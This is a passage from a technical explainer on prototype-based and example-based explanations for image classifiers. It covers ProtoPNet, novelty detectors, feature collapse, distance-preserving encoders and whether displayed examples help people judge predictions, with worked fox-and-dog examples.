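3. It converts each distance into a similarity score and keeps the highest score for each prototype. A prototype of a woodpecker's head, for example, should score highest where the photograph shows such a head.
4. The output layer multiplies each of the 2,000 scores by a weight for each species and adds up the results. These sums are the logits.

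The similarity score for a prototype p is

score = max over patches z of log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With an ε of 0.0001, a perfect match with a squared distance of 0 scores log(1/0.0001), or about 9.2. A squared distance of 0.01 scores log(1.01/0.0101), about 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores log(2/1.0001), about 0.7.

Readers may want to check whether a description of the formula squares the distance, because this changes the score. A distance of 0.1 scores 4.6 when squared to 0.01, but only 2.4 when left unsquared. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) also describes the distance as squared.

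The logarithm makes the scores hard to compare by eye. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.5 and its wing 4.4. With the same ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012. The wing's squared distance is almost nine times as large, although its score is only a third lower.

### Training and projection

The first of three training stages adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. It rewards the network for labeling images correctly, for placing at least one patch of each training image close to a prototype of the image's own species, and for keeping all of the image's patches far from the prototypes of other species. During this stage, the output weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between a prototype and any other species.

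The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from a training image of the same species. In the small example with dogs, the learned prototype at (5, 4) would move to the real image at (4, 3). After projection, every prototype is the embedding of a real patch, so the program can show where it came from by drawing a box around the area of the training image that matches the prototype most strongly.

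The last stage adjusts only the output weights, with a penalty that pushes the weights of −0.5 towards 0. Chen and colleagues want the network to rely on evidence such as "this has a woodpecker's head" rather than "this lacks a sparrow's wing".

Projection moves the prototypes, so it could change some predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only slightly and the gap between the two largest logits is large enough. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a gap of more than 20 · log 2, or about 13.9. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover close decisions, where a viewer is most likely to need an explanation.

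On cropped bird photographs, six ProtoPNets with different encoders classified between 76.1% and 80.2% of the images correctly. The same encoders without prototypes reached 74.6% to 82.3%. ProtoPNet was better with two of the encoders and worse with the other four, by at most 3.5 points. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but the combined system has 30 prototypes per species to inspect instead of ten.

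ProtoPNet satisfies premise 3 for its label, because the prototypes determine the prediction. If the woodpecker-head prototype has a weight of 1, deleting it lowers the woodpecker's logit by 6.5. Showing only the best two or three matches is still incomplete, since the other prototypes also contribute. The prototypes don't explain why the encoder places two patches close together, and later experiments have exploited this to produce misleading matches.

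### Weak matches and forced choices

An image that matches none of the prototypes may be unfamiliar. Suppose a ProtoPNet for cats and dogs has two prototypes per class, each with an output weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other.

| New image | Dog's ear | Dog's muzzle | Cat's ear | Cat's whiskers | Logit for "dog" | Logit for "cat" | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
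| Ordinary dog | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 9.2 | 1.4 | over 0.99 |
| Fox | 0.7 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 0.98 |
| Car | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.65 |

The network labels the car "dog" because it has to choose one of its classes. But the car's best match scores only 0.7, and a program could reject every image whose best match is below 2. Softmax confidence is also low. As an image moves away from all the prototypes, every score approaches 0 and the classes become equally probable, at 50% each with two classes and 0.5% each with 200. By contrast, in the ReLU networks that Hein and colleagues studied, confidence almost always grew as an input moved far from the training data.

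This protection works only if the encoder places novel images far from the prototypes. The fox's only strong match is its muzzle, but that is enough for a confidence of 0.98. A dog with its ears outside the frame could get the same scores, so no threshold on those scores would reject the fox and keep that dog.

*Toward Scalable and Unified Example-Based Explanation and Outlier Detection* (Chong, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) uses similarity to prototypes both to explain a label and to flag outliers. The classifier is a student network, which learns to imitate another network. Its prototypes are whole training images, which an algorithm repeatedly replaces during training. The explanation also marks the regions where the new image and the prototype are alike. Chong and colleagues describe the outlier detection as promising and report that it did not reduce classification accuracy.

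This design links the displayed images to the novelty score more directly than a separate search for neighbours would. Deleting a prototype can change both the label and the outlier score. As with EBE-DNN, though, the examples explain the system's answer only if the system uses the student's own label.

PIP-Net, a part-prototype network from 2023, abstains when it finds no confident match with a prototype, according to *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on models of this type (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025). Its classes can share prototypes, and training encourages it to use few of them. Its output layer allows only positive weights, so an image can earn a high score for a class only by matching a prototype. If nothing matches, every class scores close to 0, and the system can abstain. With the made-up scores in the table and a minimum logit of 2, such a system would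 abstain on the car but still call the fox a dog.

Abstaining also depends on what the prototypes show. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net trained to distinguish benign from malignant skin lesions. One of its prototypes was a coloured patch that appeared only in the photographs of benign lesions. A new type of lesion photographed with such a patch could match that prototype strongly, and the system might answer "benign" when it should abstain.

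### Prototype-based novelty detectors from 2026

Many recent novelty detectors also use prototypes, but these are usually averages. In *Prototype Fusion*, Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) compute the average embedding of each class at several layers of an existing network and scale each average to length 1. At each of these layers, the program finds a new image's highest cosine similarity to any class average. The novelty score is 1 minus the mean of these similarities.

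With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the method averaged an AUROC of 95.0% over five sets of novel images, compared with 92.7% for ESOOD, the next best detector. Its lead over ESOOD was less than 1 point when the novel images came from SVHN or from CIFAR-100, which is closer to CIFAR-10.

The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 4.41 points in AUROC and 13.58 points in false-positive rate (FPR95). Those figures compare Prototype Fusion with the third-placed detector on RegNet, another type of network. A detector called ReAct outperformed Prototype Fusion on RegNet by 3.52 points in AUROC and 6.35 in FPR95. With a ResNet-50, ReAct did poorly and Prototype Fusion had the best average.

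Comparing an image with a class average can also fail to detect the fox. In the first example of distances, the fox's embedding pointed in the same direction as the average dog's, so its novelty score at that layer would be 0. Prototype Fusion detects the fox only if other layers separate it from dogs.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DynProto*, add prototypes of novel images, which the program builds while the system is in use. Whenever a new image looks suspicious, the program stores its embedding in a list for the predicted class. It then groups the stored embeddings into clusters and averages each cluster. The score is

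S = A / (A + K·B)

where A is the sum of e^(cosine similarity/τ) over the class averages, B is the same sum over the prototypes of novel images, and K and τ are constants. A low score means that the image is probably novel.

Suppose several foxes have looked suspicious, and their average has become a prototype. Another fox has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the average dog, 0.3 to the average cat and 0.9 to the average of the earlier foxes. With τ = 0.1 and K = 1, its score is (e⁸ + e³)/(e⁸ + e³ + e⁹), or 0.27. An ordinary dog with similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 to the same three averages scores 0.95. Foxes that are easy to detect can help the system recognise one that looks much more like a dog.

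On ImageNet, with CLIP as the encoder, DynProto lowered FPR95 by 11.6 points and raised AUROC by 4.7 compared with the strongest competing method. A system that rarely receives novel images may gain less, and later fox images cannot improve the score already given to the first one. The lists can also collect familiar images. At the start, the program stores any image that scores below the 5th percentile of the training images' scores, so it would store about one ordinary image in twenty. If most of those show dogs in costumes, the system may learn to reject such images.

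Two other detectors adapt the number of prototypes to each class. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a problem with giving every class the same number. When they trained an earlier method, PALM, with six prototypes for each CIFAR-100 class, 55 pairs of prototypes from different classes almost coincided. A close match with one of these prototypes is no evidence for one class over the other. The paper illustrates the problem with leopards and tigers.

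APEX estimates how many clusters each class forms in DINOv2's latent space and gives the class that many prototypes. PID, introduced in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the number during training. It splits a prototype in two when the images assigned to it are too spread out, and removes one that lies too close to another class. The APEX and PID papers both claim better results on CIFAR-100 than earlier methods.

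### Whether a viewer can see these prototypes

Prototype Fusion and DynProto use averages as prototypes, while APEX and PID use moving averages updated with each batch of training images, so none of these four detectors has prototypes that are pictures. The training image nearest to an average can represent it poorly, as it did for the Mahalanobis detector. With Prototype Fusion, the average for dogs might also have a different nearest image at each layer.

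APEX's final score is the Mahalanobis distance from the new image to the class mean, divided by a number that depends on the quality of the class's prototypes. The prototypes also shape the encoder during training, but APEX doesn't measure the new image's distance to them, so even a perfect picture of each prototype would not show what the score measures.

DynProto could support a more useful display if the program kept the suspicious images as well as their embeddings. The program could then show the new fox beside the foxes it had flagged earlier. The viewer would see a resemblance that is evidence of novelty, which a reference set of cats and dogs can't provide.

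Other systems keep prototypes closer to real images. In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) classify images from inside the digestive tract by comparing patches with prototypes of normal and abnormal tissue. They get these prototypes by clustering patch embeddings, and can show each one as its nearest training patch. They name the clustering method as K-medoids in one place and k-means in another. The patch shown would be the exact prototype with K-medoids, which centres each cluster on a real patch, but only an approximation with k-means, which uses an average.

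A real patch can still have the wrong label. In Vasilakakis and Iakovidis's classification tests, every patch gets the label of its whole image, so healthy tissue from an image with a lesion is labelled abnormal. They acknowledge that this may bias the abnormal prototypes towards the area around a lesion. The system might then show a doctor a patch of healthy tissue as its example of "abnormal".

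### Known weaknesses and proposed remedies

Elhadri and colleagues identify the quality and number of prototypes as the main problem with part-prototype models. Researchers have proposed remedies for many of these models' individual weaknesses.

| Weakness | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Many prototypes show the same thing | ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes |
| A prototype shows the background or another misleading feature | ProtoPDebug lets users flag it and discourages the network from learning it again |
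| A single patch leaves the meaning of a prototype unclear | ProtoConcepts shows several patches for each prototype |
| The marked area is not the area that produced the match | ProtoPFaith estimates how much each pixel contributed |
| A match mixes colour with shape and texture | LucidPPN handles colour separately |

The remedies can conflict with other goals. A small set of prototypes is easier to inspect, but a larger one lets the network learn more meaningful parts. User feedback can lower accuracy when the network's useful features don't match human intuition, and careless or hostile feedback can damage the model. Elhadri and colleagues found no papers in their collection that addressed the problems of safety and practical use.

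The prototypes also vary from one training run to the next. Two networks with the same design and training data may both label a photograph "dog", one by matching a prototype to the ear and the other by matching one to the fur. Each explanation could be faithful to its own network, so a viewer shouldn't take either as the only reason to classify such a photograph as a dog.

Part-prototype models are also often overconfident on out-of-distribution images, and noise reduces their accuracy. Researchers usually test them on clean, balanced datasets of familiar classes, so a high published accuracy is weak evidence of how a model would handle the fox.

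Even a prototype that shows a single, relevant part can be ambiguous. If the fox's ear matches a Shiba Inu's, the score doesn't show whether the network matched them by orange colour, pointed shape or fur texture. LucidPPN can separate colour from the other two, but it still combines shape with texture. To identify the feature responsible, Elhadri and colleagues suggest changing one feature of the image, such as its colour, and checking whether the prototype still matches.

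## When pixel similarity and latent similarity disagree

A viewer who wonders whether colour, shape or texture made a fox's ear match a Shiba Inu's is assuming premise 4, that images close together in latent space also look alike. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this premise on ProtoPNet, which classifies birds by comparing patches of a photograph with prototypes. They split the premise into two claims, that patches with similar embeddings should look similar to people and vice versa, and found exceptions to both.

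Pixel distance is a poor measure of visible likeness, so it is not a reliable way to check such claims, even though people look at pixels.

### A line moved by one column

The original picture in this example is a grid of 5 by 5 pixels, where black is 0 and white is 1. It is black except for a white vertical line in the middle column.

| Picture compared with the original | Pixels that differ | Euclidean distance |
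|---|---|---|
| Blank (all black) | 5 | √5, about 2.24 |
| Horizontal line through the middle | 8 | √8, about 2.83 |
| Vertical line moved by one column | 10 | √10, about 3.16 |
| Vertical line moved by two columns | 10 | √10, about 3.16 |

By pixel distance, the line moved by one column ties for the worst match, behind a blank picture and a line in the wrong direction, although most people would pick it as the best. Moving the line turns five white pixels black and five black pixels white, whereas erasing it changes only five.

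The result depends on how thick the shape is. If the original has a white band three columns wide, moving it by one column still changes ten pixels, but erasing it changes fifteen, so the moved band is closer to the original than the blank image is. Thick strokes in the middle of the frame probably help explain why Sitawarin and Wagner could classify over 95% of MNIST digits correctly by pixel distance. In photographs, the background covers so many pixels that a dog on grass may be closer to a cow on grass than to the same dog on snow.

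With a good encoder, latent similarity must therefore sometimes differ from pixel similarity. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same filters across the whole image, so an object that moves a little produces much the same features as before.

### The four combinations

Two images can be near or far in input space and near or far in latent space.

| Pixels | Embeddings | Example | How to read it |
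|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Near | Two frames from a video of a sleeping dog | The match is visible, and the embeddings reflect it. The label is still only as reliable as the reference image's own label. |
| Near | Far | A bird photograph with and without faint compression artefacts | The network is responding to something people barely see. The distance is not evidence of a new object. |
| Far | Near | Two huskies in different poses and places, or a fox and a dog with the same embedding | The network has ignored some differences. Whether it should have depends on whether they matter for the class. |
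| Far | Far | A dog and a car | The two images differ. The car is novel only if it is far from every reference image, not just from this dog. |

Images that are far apart in pixels but close in latent space are the hardest to interpret, because good and bad encoders both produce them. In the content test for TRUST-LAPSE, an encoder scored better if it ignored the source of a recording. Here, the encoder rightly ignored the huskies' pose and background, but it also ignored what makes the fox different from a dog. Neither distance alone is enough to distinguish the two cases, so someone has to look at the pictures and know which differences matter.

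### How a fox can get a dog's embedding

Suppose we describe each animal by its muzzle length and tail thickness. In the training images, dogs and cats differ in muzzle length but have similar tails, so the network can classify them perfectly with an embedding that contains only muzzle length.

| Image | Muzzle | Tail | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training dog | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Training cat | 1 | 2 | 1 |
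| Fox | 5 | 9 | 5 |

The fox's measurements are 7 units from the dog's, but the distance between their embeddings is 0. Any score that depends only on this embedding therefore gives the fox and the dog the same value. A larger reference set or a different distance formula would not help, because the embedding no longer contains information about the tail. An earlier layer might still contain it.

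This is feature collapse, a term from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, by van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues. Training pulls images of a class together but does not determine where the network puts images unlike any in the training set. Collapse can even improve accuracy, since labeling two dogs correctly doesn't require telling them apart.

A classifier is sometimes right to ignore a feature. Van Amersfoort and colleagues consider an ignored measurement with a wildly abnormal value. The system should raise an alarm if the measurement comes from a patient's medical record, but the network is right to ignore it if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data can't show which case applies when the measurement never varied in a way that affected the label.

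### Different pictures with identical outputs

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* how much of a picture can change without changing a network's output. They call a network excessively invariant if its output stays the same even when the object in the picture becomes a different object.

Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that loses no information, so they could run it backwards from its last layer to a picture. The label depends only on some of the numbers in that layer, the logits. They combined the logits of one image with the remaining numbers of a second image and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first. On ImageNet, all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same while the visible content changed completely.

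Poor accuracy can't explain this result. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, slightly better than an 18-layer ResNet's 30.4% but worse than a 50-layer ResNet's 24.7%. An approximate version of the test also succeeded on an ordinary 152-layer ResNet.

Two pictures with identical logits have the same softmax confidence. They also have the same trust score if it is computed from logits, as it was in some of Jiang and colleagues' tests. This is less of a problem for scores that use a larger embedding. In the invertible network, the two pictures still differed in their unused numbers, so a distance over the whole last layer could have separated them.

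Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers are usually trained to minimise. It rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, but not for using all the relevant evidence. To demonstrate this, they added a single pixel to each MNIST training digit, whose position revealed the label. A ResNet made no errors on the training images, but misclassified 73.8% of the test images, which lacked the pixel, although the digits were still legible. In a second version, the background texture revealed the label during training but was random in the test images. The error rate was 87.8%, only slightly better than the 90% expected from guessing.

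They also proposed a remedy for invertible networks. A second classifier is trained to predict the label from the unused numbers, and the network is trained to prevent it from succeeding. This pushes evidence about the class into the logits. In the same invertible network, the error rate fell from 57.1% to 34.7% on images without the telltale pixel and from 73.7% to 60.0% on images with random textures. The paper's larger headline gains, of almost 38% and around 28%, apparently compare the new method with the ResNet. Even with the remedy, the network still relies heavily on the background, since it gets 60% of legible digits wrong when the textures are random.

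### A bird's head matched to its stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 encoders on CUB-200-2011, the photographs of 200 bird species used in the original ProtoPNet study. To test whether similar embeddings mean that things look alike, they selected photographs that the network classified correctly and in which it matched a prototype to a sensible place, such as a head prototype to the bird's head.

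They then altered each photograph too slightly for a person to notice. In one example, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than before. The network still named the right species in all the altered photographs, so an operator who checked only the labels would not have noticed a problem.

In the same example, pixel similarity and latent similarity disagree in two ways. The original and altered stomachs are nearly identical in pixels but far apart in latent space. The altered stomach also looks quite different from the prototype of a head, yet is close to it in latent space. The display is faithful, because the match with the stomach contributed to the logit, but the viewer can't see why the two match.

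To measure how often this can happen, Hoffmann and colleagues took 200 correctly classified photographs and the five prototypes that matched each one best. They counted a success if they could move at least one of the five matches to another part of the picture. They then repeated the test after adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images so that it learns to resist them.

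| Encoder and training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Photographs in which a match could be moved |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training made the matches much more stable, but a match could still be changed in about a third of the photographs. It also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, a loss few engineers would accept for a better explanation.

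Training a classifier to withstand small pixel changes may also make it ignore small changes that matter. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that turn the object into something else without affecting the prediction.

The stomach example shows that a misleading match is possible, but it doesn't show that it is common. Someone created the change on purpose, and an ordinary photograph is unlikely to contain it.

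### Removing compression artefacts

The second experiment used JPEG compression, a common change that makes image files smaller and leaves faint artefacts people usually overlook. If a museum supplies heavily compressed photographs of some bird species and a university supplies clean photographs of the others, a network could learn to recognise the artefacts instead of the birds.

Hoffmann and colleagues simulated this situation. They picked 100 of the 200 species at random, compressed all training images of those species at 20% quality and left the other images unchanged. They again trained one ProtoPNet with each of the three encoders. For each correctly classified test photograph of a compressed species, they noted which prototype matched best and then gave the network the clean version of the photograph.

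The compressed and clean versions of the photographs looked alike, but in the examples the similarity scores dropped sharply, and not all in proportion. The best-matching prototypes often differed between the two versions, so a viewer would have seen a different explanation for what looked like the same photograph.

Accuracy fell too. "Matching" in the table means that the test images of the chosen 100 species were compressed as in training.

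| Encoder | Standard training, matching test images | Standard training, clean test images | Training with random compression, matching | Training with random compression, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

Half of the species had clean photographs in both tests, so the network's answers for them could not change. Accuracy on the other half must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points, so the averages understate the drop for those species. A display of matching heads and wings would not have revealed that the network depended on the artefacts.

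To remedy this, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training image with a probability of one half, whatever its species. This made the similarity scores much steadier, but not completely stable. They say that their countermeasures reduce accuracy, but for compression the reduction was small. On clean photographs, the accuracy of networks trained with random compression ranged from 1.9 points below to 0.6 points above that of ProtoPNets trained only on clean photographs. Their lower accuracy on matching images matters little, because the artefacts no longer indicate the species.

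This remedy works only if the engineer knows what to vary. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that other kinds of noise, such as the speckle in ultrasound images, would cause similar problems, but did not test this. Lighting, zoom and camera type could also differ between sources. A mistake in a medical image would be harder to spot than a head matched to a stomach.

### Networks designed to keep images apart

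Some researchers try to prevent feature collapse by making the encoder preserve distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues do this in DUQ, a classifier that compares an embedding with a centre point for each class and treats a large distance from all of them as a sign of novelty. During training, they measure s, the rate at which the summed closeness to the class centres changes as the pixels change, and add the penalty

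λ · (s² − 1)²

where λ sets its strength. If s is 0, the network ignores small changes to the image, and the penalty is λ. If s is 1 there is no penalty, and if s is 2 the penalty is 9λ. The network therefore has a reason to react to changes, but not too strongly. A penalty only on values above 1 did not work in a small two-dimensional test, where the network remained certain in places far from the training data.

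With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the novel images, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7%. An ordinary softmax network reached 90.6%, so DUQ needed the penalty to beat it. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and made each pass through the training data take almost four times as long. On FashionMNIST, a weak penalty raised the AUROC for detecting digits from 94.8% to 95.5%, but the strongest one lowered it to 93.4%.

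The penalty doesn't rule out collapse, because it controls how the output changes in only one direction at each image, and an image with thousands of pixels can change in thousands of other directions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative for this reason. The method is also hard to train on larger tasks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until another technique replaced the penalty.

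That technique, spectral normalisation, comes with a proof. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, want an encoder h to satisfy a bound on both sides:

L₁ · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x₁, x₂)

for any two images x₁ and x₂, where d is their distance in input space and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower limit prevents collapse. In the example with muzzles and tails, an L₁ of 0.5 would require the fox's embedding to be at least 3.5 units from the dog's. The upper limit prevents a tiny change in the picture from moving the embedding very far, as happened with the bird's stomach.

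The proof uses the structure of residual networks such as ResNet, in which each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. Suppose the corrections for two inputs never differ by more than α times the distance between the inputs. Spectral normalisation enforces this condition by scaling down a block's weights whenever they could stretch distances beyond a chosen limit. Two images that enter a block 1 unit apart then leave it between 1 − α and 1 + α apart, so over n blocks, L₁ is (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ is (1 + α)ⁿ.

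Liu, Lin and colleagues combined this encoder with a Gaussian process output layer, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training embeddings, and called the combination SNGP. The table shows how well a wide 28-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 flagged novel images, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Network | SVHN as novel images | CIFAR-100 as novel images |
|---|---|---|
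| Ordinary | 78.1% | 83.5% |
| Spectral normalisation only | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Gaussian process only | 97.6% | 88.7% |
| SNGP (both) | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| Ten ordinary networks combined | 96.4% | 88.8% |

SNGP beat the ten networks in about a sixth of their running time. Its accuracy was 95.9%, compared with 96.0% for the ordinary network. But when the training data were CIFAR-100, spectral normalisation helped only when combined with an output layer that used the distances.

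*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) kept the normalised encoder but replaced the Gaussian process with something simpler, a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class's embeddings after training. The method, DDU, flags an image if its embedding has a low density. With the same type of network trained on CIFAR-10, DDU's AUROC was 97.9% for SVHN and 91.3% for CIFAR-100, compared with 94.4% and 89.4% for a score based on the softmax probabilities. The gain was smaller for CIFAR-100, whose images are closer to the training classes. On ImageNet-O, a set of novel images for networks trained on ImageNet, DDU with a ResNet-50 reached only 59.4%, compared with 50.7% for the softmax score and 50% for guessing.

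Mukhoti and colleagues also showed collapse directly by training networks on digits and comparing the densities of digits and FashionMNIST clothing. The densities overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, two older designs, but not in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation. The older networks have neither residual connections nor spectral normalisation, so this comparison changes two things at once. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that residual connections alone may account for part of the good results.

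### What the distance bound leaves open

The guarantee is loose in a deep network. With ten blocks and an α of 0.5, L₁ is about 0.001 and L₂ about 58, so two images 1 unit apart could end up anywhere from 0.001 to 58 units apart in latent space without violating it. If α reaches 1, L₁ is 0 and the guarantee no longer protects against collapse. *Probly* (2026), a software toolkit for uncertainty methods, describes DDU's encoder as approximately satisfying the two-sided condition and claims no exact bound. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) instead builds both constants into the network's design, so an engineer can control them directly.

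Even a tight bound doesn't guarantee that novel images end up farther from the training data in latent space than familiar ones. Suppose L₁ is 0.5, L₂ is 2, and a fox and a new dog are each 10 units from their nearest training dog in input space. The encoder may place the fox 5 units away and the new dog 20 units away. The fox no longer coincides with a training dog, but it still looks more familiar than the new dog.

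The choice of input distance also matters. Spectral normalisation controls straight-line distances, and the first inputs are pixels, so the proof doesn't establish that the bound preserves meaningful differences rather than pixel distance. Liu, Lin and colleagues argue that it usually does, because the upper limit suppresses reactions to noise and the lower limit preserves changes in content. But in the 5-by-5 grid, the lower limit would require the line moved by one column to stay at least L₁ · √10 from the original, and the blank to stay at least L₁ · √5 from it. A network that followed this strictly would preserve the misleading pixel distances.

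The bound also can't hold for every possible picture when an encoder compresses 3,072 pixel values into 512 numbers, because no continuous encoder can keep all such pictures apart in so few dimensions. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer account of SNGP, points out that real data usually vary in far fewer dimensions than the number of values that represent them. The encoder may therefore preserve distances among natural photographs. The implications for novel images are less clear, because they may vary in ways that the training photographs didn't.

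### Shared attributes and CLIP distance

If neither pixels nor a mathematical bound captures what people see, researchers can compare latent distance with descriptions of the images. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi et al., 2023) did this with CelebA, which labels each face for 40 possible visible attributes, and CUB-200, which labels each bird for 312. It measured distances with CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder and calculated how often two images that shared many attributes were farther apart than two random images. This would happen half the time if attributes and distance were unrelated.

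| Collection and attributes in common | Average CLIP distance | Chance of being farther apart than a random pair |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, any number | 9.49 | 50% |
| CelebA, at least 5 | 8.89 | 34% |
| CelebA, at least 7 | 8.32 | 25% |
| CUB-200, any number | 7.37 | 50% |
| CUB-200, at least 15 | 6.29 | 30% |
| CUB-200, at least 24 | 3.42 | 12% |

Images that share more attributes tend to be closer together, but the relationship is loose. Two faces with seven attributes in common were farther apart than a random pair a quarter of the time. For birds with at least 24 attributes in common, the standard deviation of the distance was 3.18, almost as large as the average distance. Some of these pairs had distances near zero, while others were about as far apart as unrelated birds.

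Another test by Rezaei and colleagues is more relevant to a display, which shows the nearest images rather than random pairs. They took the 50 images that CLIP placed nearest to a given image and counted the attributes that at least 80% of them shared. The average was 2.9 for faces and 1.5 for birds. When they instead chose 50 images that shared as many attributes as possible with the given image, the averages were 7.6 and 12.3. The second method is bound to score higher because it selects images by the attributes that the test counts, but the comparison does show that much better matches were available than the ones CLIP placed nearby.

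Attributes are only a rough substitute for visible likeness. Two photographs of smiling women with brown hair may share several attributes but look nothing alike, and a striking resemblance may come from something the listed attributes don't cover. The test also used CLIP, a general-purpose encoder, so a classifier's own embeddings could match the attributes better or worse than CLIP's.

PRIME mainly aims to describe groups of images on which a classifier does badly. It first gives every image tags such as "grass" or "black" and then looks for combinations of tags with low accuracy. One classifier recognised 82% of foxes overall but only 48% of those standing in dry grass. A display of examples could use the same tags to caption each neighbour, listing those it shares with the new image and those it lacks. This would help keep viewers from assuming that nearby images are alike in every way.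 The captions could be wrong, though. In a check on 100 butterfly photographs, the tagging program that Rezaei and colleagues used had a precision of 87% and found 82% of the correct tags.

### Choosing examples by human similarity

An engineer could also train an encoder to match human judgements of similarity. People might pick the odd one out from sets of three pictures, and training would adjust the encoder until the other two were usually closest together. A display that used this encoder would show neighbours that look alike to most people. Premise 4 would then be much more likely to hold, but premise 3 could fail, because the classifier and its scores may still use the old embeddings.

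Suppose the classifier's own encoder places the fox 1 unit from a husky, 2 from a Shiba Inu and 4 from the nearest cat. The trust score for "dog" is 4/1 = 4. The encoder trained on human judgements places the Shiba Inu closest, so the display shows it beside the trust score. The Shiba Inu looks convincing to the viewer but has no effect on the score, which stays at 4 if it is deleted from the reference set. Deleting the husky instead lowers the score to 4/2 = 2.

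A display that chooses neighbours with an encoder matched to human judgements of similarity could hide the failures a viewer most needs to know about. People can hardly tell a clean photograph of a bird from a compressed one, so the encoder should place the two together. If the classifier depends on compression artefacts, the clean photograph would appear beside a nearly identical image of the right species even when the classifier gets it wrong. The original embeddings would have shown an unusually large distance or an odd neighbour.

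The display can stay faithful if the engineer uses the same encoder for the display and the score. This is easiest for a novelty score, which can use any encoder that separates new images from familiar ones. The score would then measure how unusual the image would look to people, not how unusual it is for the classifier, and the caption should make this clear. For the label, the system would have to use the prediction of a classifier that runs on the displayed embeddings, as with EBE-DNN. This might reduce accuracy if the task depends on details that people rarely notice, such as the texture of a cell.

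Another option is to keep the old classifier and show two rows of images, one for each encoder. If the rows are similar, the classifier's neighbours are the ones people would choose. If the classifier's row contains huskies in snow and the other contains Shiba Inus, the viewer has reason to suspect that the background influenced the label.

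## Whether examples help people judge predictions

A viewer who sees a fox labeled "dog" beside images of huskies in snow may doubt the label or accept it. According to Premise 5, people judge predictions better when they see such images. The most direct test is to ask people to accept a classifier's right predictions and reject its wrong ones, then check their answers against the correct labels. People can like an explanation, or find it convincing, and still make these decisions badly.

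### Counting good decisions

Suppose a classifier labels 100 images and gets 80 right. A lenient viewer accepts 95% of the right predictions and rejects 40% of the wrong ones. A strict viewer accepts 85% of the right predictions and rejects 70% of the wrong ones.

| Outcome | Lenient viewer | Strict viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 8 | 14 |
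| Good decisions in total | 84 | 82 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 12 | 6 |
| Right predictions rejected | 4 | 12 |

Both viewers do better than a system that accepts every prediction, which makes 80 good decisions. The lenient viewer makes the most good decisions but accepts twice as many errors as the strict viewer. The strict viewer accepts 6 fewer errors but rejects 8 more right predictions, so the strict viewer is preferable if accepting an error is more than 8/6, or about 1.3, times as bad as rejecting a right prediction. This is likely if an accepted error means a missed tumour and a needless rejection means that a colleague looks at the scan again.

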